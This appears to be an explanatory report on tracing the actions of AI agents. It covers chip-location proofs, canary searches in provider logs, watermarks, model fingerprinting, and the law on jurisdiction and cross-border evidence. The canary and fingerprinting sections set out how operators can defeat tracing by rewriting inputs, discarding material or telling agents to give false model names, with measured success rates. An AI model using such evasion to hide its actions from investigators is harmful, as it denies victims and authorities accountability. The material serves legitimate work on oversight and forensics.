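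Under the 2025 proposal for a secure device, delay measurements are expected to be precise only to the country level. That seems optimistic for much of Europe, where a signal can cross several countries in a few milliseconds, but it is realistic for a large country with testers nearby. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likewise notes that users close to the border of a restricted country may need unusually accurate measurements. To protect privacy, the secure-device proposal also describes a method in which the device measures the delay itself and reveals only that it is in a permitted area. An investigator would then learn less, perhaps only that the call did not run in a forbidden country.

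The precision depends heavily on how much the timing of honest replies varies, because a tester has to accept the slowest of them. Each extra millisecond of tolerance lets an attacker hide about 100 km of relay. *5G CATS* (2026) examined this for chips that reply over a mobile network. On ordinary 5G, honest round trips took between about 27 and 57 ms, mainly because the network schedules when each device may transmit. A relay over 750 km of fibre changed the median by less than 1 ms. In a simulation of 5G's low-delay service, the variation fell to 2.6 ms, enough to hide a relay of about 260 km, and the test rejected every reply that came through a 300 km relay.

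Chips that were not relayed still failed the test occasionally in that design, so it suspends a chip that fails until the next successful test and treats it as relayed only after a pattern of failures. An investigator should likewise not treat one slow reply as proof of relaying.

These methods were designed to check where a chip is now, but an investigator usually asks about a call that ended weeks ago. Delay can't be measured afterward, so the provider would have to test its chips regularly, keep the signed results, and record which chips served each call. Large models often run on many chips at once, though these are usually close together. A provider that kept such records could give much better evidence than a region name in a log, but today an investigator generally has to rely on the region name.

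### Where the effect happened

Even if the model provider could prove that its model selected order 7743 using chips in Frankfurt, and the tool company and supplier could prove that their steps ran on machines in Virginia and Singapore, the evidence would not include Vietnam. This is because no program in the chain ran there, and the factory was only waiting for its parts.

To find where the action took effect, an investigator would use business records instead. The supplier's order may include the factory's delivery address, which the investigator could find from the order number without knowing where any of the computers were. If the order gives only a shipping company's warehouse in Malaysia, the investigator has to ask the company where the parts were going next. The financial loss could be in yet another country if a foreign company owns the factory or the factory's customer bears the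 cost of the delay.

If the provider had processed the call in Spain instead, the model could have returned the same order number, and the same factory would have run short. The change of location could still affect jurisdiction.

Logs can also fail to show where a digital action affects people. If an agent deletes a customer record from a database with copies in Singapore and Tokyo, the database's logs can show when each copy changed. They won't show that a clinic in Jakarta needed the record that morning unless the record names the clinic or the clinic reports the problem.

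## Tracing an observed effect back to a model account

In the cases so far, an investigator could usually follow something from the affected system towards the operator, such as a login, a token or a signed receipt. Suppose instead that an agent with no identifier keeps placing false orders with the distributor in Osaka. It uses different rented computers from day to day and gives the names of companies that don't exist. The distributor can describe every order in detail, but as in the Hugging Face case, another company holds the account records. Here that company is the model provider, and in its log the agent may look like any honest purchasing agent.

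Chocron and colleagues propose a way to search for the account. An authority places a distinctive signal, called a canary, in something the agent is about to read. The agent's software normally passes what it reads to the model, so the canary ends up in the provider's log next to the account that called the model.

### How the search works

The authority could be the police, a platform's abuse team or a company that runs internet infrastructure. It needs an existing arrangement with the providers, so that they can tell its requests from a stranger's. The search has four steps:

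1. The authority finds out what the agent reads and chooses canaries that fit. On the distributor's website, a canary could be a stock reference code.
2. It puts the canaries where the agent will read them and notes the time when the agent does so.
3. It sends the canaries and a short time window to every provider that takes part. The window has to allow for queues and inaccurate clocks.
4. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in the window and ranks those that match. It can then warn the account holder, suspend the account, or give the result to the authority for an investigation.

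The search needs no help from the operator, and people who run agents don't have to register beforehand. The provider must store the text, time, session and account of each call for a while, and keep the request secret from the operator. The amount of work depends on how many sessions were active in the time window, not on the size of the whole log.

If the agent accepts messages, the authority can simply reply with the canary. Otherwise the authority has to predict where the agent will go next. The agent in Osaka may check the stock page every morning, and an agent working through a company's staff list will probably write to the next person on it. If the prediction is wrong, the agent never reads the canary and the search finds nothing, but it doesn't implicate anybody else.

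### Searching for exact text

The simplest canary is a piece of text that is unlikely to appear anywhere else, such as the code RMA-7T4Q19. The distributor's server could show this code only to the suspicious visitor at 10:42. The providers would then search for it in sessions from 10:40 to 10:45. In tests where the operator did nothing to avoid tracing, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they had put into a conversation or a server's reply.

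Ordinary processing can still lose a code before it reaches the model. Speech recognition may transcribe it incorrectly, and a program that summarises web pages may leave it out. Whether the code survives depends largely on where it is placed. When a language model extracted the text of web pages, a visible code survived more than 60% of the time in each of the eight best positions.

The authority doesn't always have to plant text, because any text the agent read will work if it is long enough to be unique within the window. In the case of the cancelled order, the model read a list of three orders from the supplier's database before it chose the wrong one. The supplier could ask an authority to send the three order numbers and the time to the providers, and the provider in Frankfurt could find the Dublin operator's account without help from the tool company in Virginia. For accidents, this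 is probably the most useful form of the search, because it works after the event for as long as the provider keeps its log.

A match shows only that a session contained the text. Another customer's agent may have visited the same page, or an employee in Osaka may have pasted the strange order into a chatbot to ask about it. So the provider has to check whether the rest of the session fits the distributor's records.

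The same search could also reveal who reads a website. A government that put canaries on an opposition party's pages could ask providers for every account whose agent had read them. Chocron and colleagues want providers to accept only authorised requests with a legitimate basis, limit how many an authority can make, and keep a record for audit. How well these rules prevent abuse depends on who counts as an authority.

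### Searching for meaning

An operator who wants to avoid tracing can have software rewrite whatever the agent reads, which destroys any exact code. Against such operators, Chocron and colleagues use canaries that lie in the meaning, style or structure of the content. In a phone call, a canary might be the caller's mood or how the caller frames the problem. On a website, it might be the kind of page. The agent needs some of this information to do its job, so software that removes it should also make the agent less effective. The provider looks for these canaries with a trained classifier that scores each session for each possible signal.

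A single signal of this kind is not enough to identify anyone, because many callers are angry. The authority therefore draws k signals at random from a longer list and keeps the selection secret from the operator, who may know the whole list. A session counts as a match if the classifier finds at least m of the k signals. The list for conversations had 30 signals, which allows 142,506 different sets of five.

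The rule tolerates some lost signals and still excludes most unrelated sessions. Suppose each signal appears in a share q of ordinary conversations, independently of the others. The chance that an unrelated conversation matches is then

P = Σ C(k, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from m to k

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i signals from k. If each signal appears in a fifth of conversations, about 0.3% of them contain at least six out of nine. Real signals are not independent, so the false-match rate has to come from tests.

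### Tests on conversations, web pages and cyber agents

For the conversation test, a language model wrote 200,000 exchanges of twelve messages each, and the researchers used about 180,000 unmarked ones to measure false matches. For the web test, they took pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, marking 10,000 and leaving about 200,000 unmarked. In the cyber test, a small agent tried to solve 15 practice hacking puzzles. The researchers recorded 300 sessions without canaries and used half to measure false matches.

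The table gives the results for five signals.

| Test | Matches required | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewriting | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Cyber sessions | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The false-match rates depend on how many signals must match. If the web search required all five, its false-match rate would fall to 2.0%, but the search would find only 86.3% of the marked pages.

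General rewriting changed the wording without any knowledge of the signals. Targeted rewriting used the full list of possible signals, but without knowledge of which the authority had chosen, and it nearly defeated the search in conversations. The search worked much better against it on web pages, because a page repeats its purpose in its menus, headings and text, while each signal in a conversation appeared in only one message.

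Using more signals makes recovery more robust to rewriting. With nine signals in a conversation, targeted rewriting cut recovery only from 100% to 84.7%. It also made the messages about twice as long and lost 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers in them. In cyber tests, it cut the share of puzzles the agent solved from 39% to 17% with six signals and from 31% to 9% with seven. But Chocron and colleagues point out that these losses were measured in different settings from the results in the table, so we don't know how much performance an operator would lose by bringing recovery down to 19.2%. Lost names and numbers are also an indirect measure of performance. A scam agent might manage well enough without them, and the conversation test didn't measure whether it would persuade fewer people.

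An operator could instead have its agent ignore everything that might contain canaries. This would prevent a match, but because the operator doesn't know the authority's choice, the agent would also have to discard a lot of harmless material. In the tests, with seven or nine signals and stricter thresholds, it would have discarded 84.0% of unmarked conversations, 45.9% of web pages and 42.7% of cyber sessions. An agent running scams would be of little use if it had to ignore five out of six people who write to it, but one searching thousands of computers for weak ones could probably skip some and still be useful.

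The detection rates are best treated as provisional. The marked web pages and cyber sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more material, and Chocron and colleagues did not run a comparison with equal lengths. The 96.4% rate in the cyber test at five signals represents 27 of only 28 marked sessions, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 82% to 99%. They also chose the cyber classifier's sensitivity after seeing how different values performed. None of the sessions came from a real provider's log, where an order for connectors would be mixed in with translations, homework and code.

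### One true session among 50,000

A low false-match rate can still produce a long list of suspects. A stricter search for conversations, with at least six out of nine signals, found 79% of the marked ones and falsely matched 0.20% of the others. Suppose a provider had 50,000 sessions active in the window and the agent was behind one of them. On average, the search would produce

```
false matches   50,000 × 0.0020 = 100
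true matches         1 × 0.79   = 0.79
```

A session picked at random from this list has less than a 1% chance of being the right one. The settings in the table above would do worse, producing 750 false matches at the rate for conversations and 5,300 at the rate for web pages.

The authority can repeat the search with fresh signals. If the two rounds are independent, the expected number of false matches in both is 0.2 (50,000 × 0.002²), and the agent's session has a 62% chance of matching both times (0.79²). Over many such searches, about three quarters of the sessions that match both times would be the right ones. With a third round, the provider could relax the rule that a session must match every time.

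| Rule | Expected false matches | Chance of finding the agent's session |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 100 | 79% |
| Match in both of two rounds | 0.2 | 62% |
| Match in at least two of three rounds | 0.6 | 89% |

These figures probably understate the number of false matches. A long conversation, or one in which the customer's mood keeps changing, contains more of the possible signals than most, so it is more likely to match in every round. If one in ten of the first round's false matches matched again in the second, ten would remain instead of 0.2. The same dependence between rounds makes the agent's own session easier to find twice. If it matches once, it will probably match again, so the chance of finding it in both rounds could be anywhere from 62% to 79%.

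The provider also has to decide whether a second match means the same session or the same account. If the agent starts a new session for every order, only its account stays the same, so the provider has to compare accounts. But a customer-service company that ran 5,000 of the 50,000 sessions would have about ten false matches in each round, so it would almost certainly appear on both lists. The provider would have to allow for the size of each account before treating a second match as evidence.

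Chocron and colleagues describe the output as a ranked list for an abuse team to review, like the alerts from an intrusion detection system. Besides the canaries, the team can use the provider's log, which also contains the model's answers. If the distributor received an order for 5,000 connectors at 10:44, the team can look for a session in which the model requested that order at that time. This should clear most of the hundred quickly, but employees may read the conversations of a hundred customers who have done nothing wrong. Chocron and colleagues say the threshold should reflect the consequences of a mistake, so a provider might send a warning on evidence that would not justify closing an account.

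### Watermarks

A text watermark is a pattern in what the model writes, unlike a canary, which is placed in what the agent reads. In a common design, a secret rule divides the possible next words into two groups, and the model is slightly more likely to pick words from one of them. Someone who knows the rule can count the words from each group and estimate whether the model wrote the text. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies already use watermarks commercially, and tests a version that can carry a message of up to 64 bits, such as a user number or a time.

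A simple watermark can at best prove which model produced a text, not which account. Chocron and colleagues write this of watermarks in general, but a provider could put an account number in the newer kind. Sixteen bits are enough for 65,536 accounts and 32 bits for about 4.3 billion. *Look It Up* (2026) reports nearly perfect recovery of 16 to 24 bits from texts of 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), with weaker results for some chat models on very short texts. In *WeaveMark* (2026), Park, Lee and colleagues recovered 89.8% of 32-bit messages from texts of the same length, compared with 20.8% for an earlier method. They still recovered 86.0% of 16-bit messages after substituting a tenth of the text.

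Such a number would lead to an account only if the provider had chosen to include it and then looked it up in its customer records. A misread number could point to the wrong customer. But with a watermark of this kind, the distributor could start tracing from an email it received last month, without waiting for the agent to come back. The watermark would be most useful for scam letters and fake reviews, where the victim has about a page of the model's text.

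Most of an agent's actions leave much less text. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the signal is largely lost when a decision becomes a short tool call, such as sending an email or saving a bookmark. The cancellation in Singapore consisted of a tool name and the number 7743, neither of which has room for a hidden message.

Some researchers therefore put the mark in the agent's choices. *AgentMark* (2026) has the model give a probability for each possible next step. The agent's software then picks steps in a way that encodes an identifier over many choices. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the agent should work as well as before. The method doesn't require changes to the model, but someone has to build it into the agent. An operator who places false orders would leave it out. An honest operator could include it, though a signed identifier would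 usually be simpler.

### Recognising the model or the product

A model fingerprint is a set of habits that distinguishes one model from others. An earlier tool, LLMmap, identifies a model from its answers to eight questions, but the victim of an attack usually can't question the attacker's model. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) instead uses decoy services that seem to hold passwords and other secrets. To obtain these secrets, the attacking agent has to state which model it uses and write short texts, such as a note about a planned change. On two of these decoys, the method picked the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs.

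Most of that accuracy came from agents that gave the right name. The writing alone identified the model in about half the runs. In a separate test with six models, the researchers told the agents to give a false name, and they did so in 92% of runs. Identification by stated name fell from 95% to 8%, but identification by writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. Writing style is therefore better evidence than the stated name when an operator is trying to hide.

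Pasquini and colleagues also identified the harness, the software that runs the model in a loop and carries out its tool calls. They looked at such things as how long it waits for a slow reply and whether it hides passwords from the model. In tests with four harnesses, they named the right one in 92% of runs. They cite an older system, Trace, which recognised the model family from typed commands in 98% of sessions, although it chose among only seven models and was tested in a single scenario.

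Agents that use a web browser can also be identified by how they type, scroll and move the mouse. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum, and had seven agent products and 56 students use it. Some products paste text into a form all at once, some press keys a few thousandths of a second apart, and several jump straight to a button without moving the mouse. A classifier trained on this behavior told the products from each other and from the students almost perfectly. It detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught one. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, also used details of the network connection and separated six kinds of agent, human visitors and ordinary crawlers with 100% accuracy. Both were controlled tests with a short list of candidates. A real website would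 also be visited by products that the classifier had never seen, and developers can change how their products behave in the next version.

Recognising the model behind a browser agent is harder. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded clicks, scrolling and pauses from 14 models on Wikipedia and Amazon. Their classifier identified the best-recognised model with an F1 score of 96%, a measure that counts both missed and false identifications. A classifier trained on one harness and tested on another did close to guessing. With training examples from both, the average score was between 74% and 81%. Models missing from the training data were hard to recognise as unknown. Lugoloobi and colleagues see the technique mainly as a danger, because a malicious website could recognise the visiting model and choose an attack that works on it.

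Network observers can also sometimes tell which agent is in use from patterns in its encrypted traffic, without reading the content. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) distinguished among 50 agents this way with 86.7% accuracy.

None of these methods can identify the account, because thousands of customers may use the same model in the same product and leave the same signs. But they can indicate which provider to ask. If the distributor knew that a particular company's model was probably behind the orders, an authority could start the canary search with that company instead of sending it to every provider. A wrong guess would waste time but would not accuse anyone, as long as the authority treated the guess only as a reason to search. The guess helps less with an open-weight model, because dozens of companies may offer the same model and the operator may be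 running it without any of them.

### Where the trail ends

A canary search depends on a provider's logs, so it can't find an agent whose model runs on the operator's own machines. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their scope, but they include agents that use open-weight models that a company hosts for its customers, since those calls also go through an account. They argue that the search still covers most capable agents, because hosted models are easier to use and give operators the best abilities. As examples, they mention a suspected Chinese state group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty targets, and a single person who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies.

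These cases show that some serious attackers use hosted models, but not that most do. Anthropic itself reported the first case, while an attacker who runs a model privately has no provider to report them. If tracing through providers became routine, more attackers would have a reason to run their own models. To trace a self-hosted agent, investigators have to rely on older kinds of evidence, such as payments, machine rental records and any files the agent leaves behind. A fingerprint may still identify the model, but the company that released the model usually has no record of who downloaded and ran it.

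If the operator buys model calls through a reseller, the provider's log shows the reseller's account, which may carry the traffic of thousands of customers, so the reseller has to search its own records for the same session. It may have kept only each customer's token count, which is all it needs for billing.

Even the right account may lead to the wrong person if the operator used a false name or a stolen API key. Finding the account can still be useful, because the provider can close it and stop the agent. But Chocron and colleagues' method identifies only the account, so an investigator still has to link it to a legal person.

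The search also has to happen quickly. Searching by meaning requires the text of each session, or the model's internal activity while it read that text, and Chocron and colleagues envisage storing this only briefly. Providers may delete the text of calls after a set period or never store it, so there may be nothing left to search if a victim takes three weeks to notice the damage. An authority could ask providers to preserve the logs for a given hour as soon as it receives a complaint, but it would not yet know which provider had the session.

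An agent that never returns can't read a new canary. The ordering agent visited the supplier's database once, cancelled the order and had no reason to come back. Only text it had already read could identify its session, so a second round of the search would be impossible. The method works best on agents that stay active, such as those that run scams, harass someone or probe a network for days.

Finally, the provider must be willing to search. Chocron and colleagues assume an honest provider that answers authorised requests. The provider behind the orders in Osaka may be in a country where no Japanese authority can compel it to answer.

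## Jurisdiction and access to evidence held abroad

Suppose Japanese police learn that a model provider in California probably has the log of the false orders in Osaka. They can't simply order the company to hand it over. Jurisdiction is a state's legal power to make rules for an act, judge it or enforce a decision about it, and each of these powers has its own limits. A state can often apply its law to something that happened abroad and hear the case in its own courts. But its officers may not search an office or seize a computer in another country without that country's consent.

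An international court made this distinction in 1927 in the *Lotus* case, after a French ship hit a Turkish one on the high seas and eight people died. The court held that no state may use its power on another state's territory without permission. But it allowed Turkey to try an officer of the French ship, who had since landed in Turkey, because the deaths had happened on a Turkish ship.

### Six states and one cancelled order

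A state usually justifies applying its law by citing conduct on its territory, effects there, or the nationality or place of establishment of someone involved. Six states have at least one of these grounds in the case of the cancelled order.

| State | Ground | Whom it can easily reach |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | The manager gave her instruction there | The manager and her employer |
| Ireland | The operator has its establishment there | The operator and its records |
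| Germany | The model ran there | The data centre and any local office of the provider |
| United States | The request passed through Virginia | The tool company and its log |
| Singapore | The database changed there | The supplier and its database |
| Vietnam | The factory ran short of parts there | The factory |

No general rule of international law ranks these claims, so all six states could apply their law to the same cancellation. The German and American claims look weakest, because nobody in either country gave an instruction or lost anything. They also depend on routing. If the provider had processed the call in Spain, Germany would have had no basis for its claim, while Ireland's and Vietnam's claims would not have changed. Proof of where a model ran therefore matters less for jurisdiction than one might expect.

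Vietnam has the strongest interest in the outcome but the least power to affect it. States that base jurisdiction on effects usually require those effects to be substantial and foreseeable, and the operator could argue that nobody in Dublin was thinking of a Vietnamese factory. That argument would be weaker if the list of orders included the factory's address. But even if a Vietnamese court ruled against the operator, the factory would have to ask an Irish court to recognise the judgment. The Irish court would probably consider whether the operator had been present in Vietnam or had accepted the Vietnamese court's authority.

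The factory could sue in Ireland instead, since EU rules let claimants sue a company where it has its seat. The Irish judge might then have to apply Vietnamese law, because the EU's rules for claims outside contracts normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred. Those rules disregard where indirect consequences occur, so the operator could argue that Singaporean law applies because the damage occurred there and the shortage was only an indirect consequence.

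### Which agents the EU AI Act covers

Cooley describes the EU's AI Act as applying globally to companies that place AI on the EU market. Article 2 also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its aims, refers to output *intended* for use in the EU. A company in Toronto could therefore argue that the Act doesn't apply if a customer sent a result to Lisbon without the company's knowledge.

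The Act's terms differ from those used so far. A "provider" is the company that develops an AI system and offers it under its own name, and a "deployer" is whoever uses the system professionally. For the ordering agent, the Dublin operator would be the provider and the manager's employer would be a deployer. The company that runs the underlying model has separate duties.

Most agents that fall under the Act have no logging duty, because the duty applies only to high-risk systems. These include systems for listed uses, such as choosing job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and safety parts of certain regulated products. Agents have no category of their own, so whether one is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. Ranking job applicants is normally a listed use, but cancelling orders for connectors is not. An employer that uses a general office agent to rank applicants may become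 a provider under the Act, with a provider's duties.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) should clarify the borderline cases. According to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the Commission's draft covers complex and agentic systems, and the Commission took comments until 23 June before preparing a final version.

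Under *Article 12*, as presented on the European Commission's page, high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their life, including events that help to identify risks and monitor the systems' operation. The article doesn't mention tool calls, delegated tokens or trace numbers. It specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must show, for example, when each use began and ended and who verified the result.

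Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months. *Article 26*, on the European Commission's site, sets the same minimum for deployers, who must also report serious incidents and cooperate with the authorities. Both retention duties cover only logs under the company's own control, so neither would require the operator to obtain the supplier's log from Singapore. Data protection law can shorten the retention period.

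The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety part to exclude software that only makes a service more efficient or convenient, so most agents that order parts for a factory probably don't qualify. Its new list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems includes "agentic AI" as an example of an emerging technology.

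The Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office stronger powers to obtain records from companies it supervises directly, such as those that build a system on their own model. The Office can demand information, inspect a company, and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. It can fine a company within five years of an infringement. But a company may delete the log after six months, so for most of those five years the Office could lack the record it needs to prove the infringement.

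### The United States, Singapore and China

The United States has no general federal law that requires operators to log what their agents do. NIST's project on agent identity is voluntary. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) takes the project as a sign that authoritative American standards are coming, but a standard binds a company only if a contract, regulator or court adopts it. Some industries have older record-keeping duties. For example, brokers must keep many business records for three or six years, whether a person or a program created them.

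Singapore published a governance framework for agents in January 2026. It advises companies to limit an agent's access, give the agent its own identity, monitor its actions, and name people who remain accountable for it. This is close to what an investigator would want, but the framework is only guidance, so the supplier in Singapore may keep accepting requests from agents that don't identify themselves.

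China's May guidelines mostly leave agent identity to future research, but since 2017 its Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. These logs can show that an agent platform contacted a server, but not why. Kurtz and Krawiecka note that amendments to the law, in force since 1 January 2026, added provisions on AI and extended its reach abroad. China also requires providers to put their name or code and a content number in the metadata of AI-generated files. This helps to trace a fake image, but not an action such as cancelling an order.

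| | Binding duty to keep logs | Identity for agents |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Six months for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | No general duty |
| United States | Only in some industries | Voluntary NIST work |
| Singapore | No duty specific to agents | Recommended |
| China | Six months for network logs | Research and planning |

A company can meet European, American and Chinese requirements for keeping logs by storing six months of records in each region, so on this point Kurtz and Krawiecka exaggerate when they call the three systems fundamentally incompatible. Serious conflicts begin when an authority in one country asks for a log stored in another.

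### Asking a company, a court or a government

The police in Osaka could start by asking the provider for help. American law generally lets a communications company give basic account records to a foreign authority, but forbids it to hand over the content of messages without an American court order. The law dates from 1986, and courts have not settled how far it covers calls between an agent and a model. A cautious provider may therefore give the police a customer's name but withhold the session that shows what the agent did.

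Meanwhile, the police should ask the provider to preserve the data, which means keeping a copy without disclosing it. Japan and the United States are both parties to the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, which requires each member to have a contact point available 24 hours a day. Data preserved under the treaty must be kept for at least 60 days, to give the requesting state time to make a formal request. The police need some idea of the account or the time of the session so that the provider can tell which logs to preserve.

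The formal request is called mutual legal assistance. The Japanese authorities send it to the US Justice Department, which checks it and passes it to a prosecutor. To get message content, the prosecutor must obtain a warrant from a judge by meeting the American standard of proof. The provider then sends the data back through the same offices. Each step protects the customer, but any office can return the request if a date or a legal explanation is missing.

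The CLOUD Act, an American law of 2018, gives authorities two shortcuts to evidence held abroad. American authorities can require a provider under US jurisdiction to produce data it controls, such as logs, wherever the data is stored. Authorities in countries that have signed an agreement with the United States can send orders for data in serious criminal cases directly to American providers, though they may not target Americans. The first two agreements, with the United Kingdom and Australia, took effect in October 2022 and January 2024.

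EU prosecutors have also been able to order data directly from providers since 18 August 2026, when the e-Evidence Regulation began to apply. If the false orders had gone to a shop in Lisbon, a Portuguese authority could send a European Production Order to the office or representative that the provider must have in the EU. The provider has 10 days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency. Authorities can request data that only identifies a customer when investigating any crime, but they can normally request message content only if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least three years. They can also order a provider to preserve data for 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension.

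It's uncertain how well this works for agents. The regulation covers services that store or process data for their users, but only if storage is a defining part of the service. A cloud host clearly qualifies, but a model provider that keeps calls briefly to detect abuse might argue that it sells answers rather than storage. Searching for planted signals is also a problem, because an order should normally identify a user or account unless its sole purpose is to find out who the user is, and a judge may hesitate to let a provider search 50,000 sessions for one suspect.

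The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention could extend direct or faster access to more countries. It would let authorities in one member country ask a provider in another for a customer's identity and expect an answer within 30 days. The protocol takes effect after five ratifications, but only Serbia and Japan had ratified it by the end of 2024. Investigators should therefore check the Council of Europe's current list before relying on the protocol.

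The UN Convention against Cybercrime opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, and more than 60 states signed it there. It remains open for signature until 31 December 2026 and will not enter into force until 40 states ratify it. The convention would help states share electronic evidence of crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Critics fear that governments will also use it against dissidents, because each state decides which acts it punishes that severely.

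### Ten months for a 30-day log

The table compares the legal deadlines with the average time for mutual legal assistance, which the European Commission estimated when it proposed the e-Evidence rules in 2018.

| Route | Time to an answer |
|---|---|
| EU production order in an emergency | 8 hours |
| Ordinary EU production order | 10 days |
| Request for a customer's identity under the Budapest protocol, once in force | 30 days |
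| Older European Investigation Order | Up to 120 days |
| Mutual legal assistance | About 10 months |

Logs often disappear sooner. For example, AWS's API log covers only 90 days by default. OpenAI's documentation has long listed 30 days as the usual limit for keeping API content to detect abuse, and some customers can arrange for OpenAI to keep none.

If the distributor notices the false orders after three weeks and the provider deletes sessions after 30 days, the police have nine days to find the right provider and get a preservation request to it. An EU production order that arrived within those nine days would also be in time, because the provider must preserve the data on receipt, even though the deadline for answering falls on day 31 or later. A request for mutual legal assistance on its own would arrive far too late.

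A preserved log can still be deleted before investigators abroad obtain it. American law requires a provider to keep data for 90 days at the government's request, with an extension of another 90, but an average cross-border request for evidence would take about four months longer than that. The investigators would need another way to protect the data, such as an American court order. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is also too short unless somebody asks for preservation in time.

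### When one law forbids what another demands

Privacy law can require a company to delete a log that a court may later want. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may keep personal data only as long as it needs the data. Exceptions for legal claims help only if someone knows a claim is coming. The factory took two weeks to notice the shortage, and by then the operator could have lawfully deleted the conversation.

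In May 2025, a New York judge in the newspapers' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments. The general duty ended that September, after the company had kept the conversations of millions of people who had nothing to do with the case. A preservation order limited to one account or one hour would cover far fewer unrelated conversations.

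Other laws restrict sending data abroad. Under the GDPR, a foreign court's order is not enough by itself to justify a transfer, so a company needs a treaty, such as one on mutual legal assistance, or another legal ground. China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without the government's approval. If the provider in the Osaka case were Chinese, it could break Chinese law by answering the Japanese police directly. The American ban on disclosing message content similarly limits what foreign investigators can obtain.

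A company may have to hand over evidence even when a foreign law forbids it. The US Supreme Court held in 1987 that a French law against handing over documents did not stop American courts from ordering a French company to produce them. The judge should weigh factors such as both countries' interests, the importance of the documents, and whether the other side can get them another way. Under the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, a provider can object within 10 days if complying with an order would conflict with the law of a country outside the EU, and a court in the state that issued the order decides.

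Data localisation rules, which require companies to keep data or a copy of it inside a country, can help the local police, but they split the records of a single run between countries. A company might have to keep the model's session in one country and the tool calls in another, and be unable to join them lawfully in either. Storing a log abroad also doesn't protect it from a state that has power over the company, as the CLOUD Act shows.

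Companies may also withhold logs as trade secrets. The full input of a model call can reveal the operator's suppliers, prices and instructions to its agent. Courts can limit who reads such material or let the company remove parts of it. For the cancelled order, an investigator could begin with the order number, the time and the account name, which reveal almost nothing about how the agent works.

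### The factory's claim

Most of the procedures above are for criminal cases, and an accidental error by an ordering agent is unlikely to be a crime. The factory would therefore have to bring a civil case and collect the evidence itself.

The factory could ask a court in Singapore to make the supplier disclose whose login cancelled the order. Courts in Singapore, Ireland and other common-law countries can order a company that became innocently involved in a wrong to identify the person responsible. The supplier would name the tool company. The factory could then apply to a federal court in Virginia for the log that leads to Dublin, because American law lets a party to foreign proceedings request documents from a company in the court's district. The judge may refuse, and the factory would be paying lawyers in two countries before suing the operator.

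After finding the operator, the factory still needs a legal basis for its claim. If it has a contract with the manager's employer, it could claim against the employer for the late parts, and the employer could then claim against the operator. Software contracts often limit such claims to the fees paid. If there is no contract, courts in many legal systems are reluctant to award compensation for purely financial losses caused by carelessness, even when nobody disputes who was careless.

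The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives claimants more help with evidence, but this factory can't use it because only individuals can claim. They can claim for injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they don't use professionally, so a person whose home agent deletes the family's photographs might have a case. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can usually sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. Member states must apply the directive through national laws by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date.

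A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's log. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets, and it can require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form. If the company doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A missing log can therefore count against the company that should have kept it, which gives companies a stronger incentive to keep logs than a voluntary standard does. But the order applies to a defendant, so the claimant must already know whom to sue.

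The European Commission also proposed an AI liability directive that would have let people request evidence before suing if they suspected that a high-risk AI system had harmed them. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Claims based on fault, including most claims between companies, still depend on each country's rules.

### Harm that nobody intended

The break-in at Hugging Face renewed an argument about who should be held responsible when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it on purpose. In the United States, the argument is mainly about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal hacking law under which Amazon sued Perplexity. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) interprets the appeals court's decision in that case to mean that a person, not the agent, accesses a computer. It is still difficult to decide which person. OpenAI's role in the July break-in is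 not in dispute, but intent is harder to prove.

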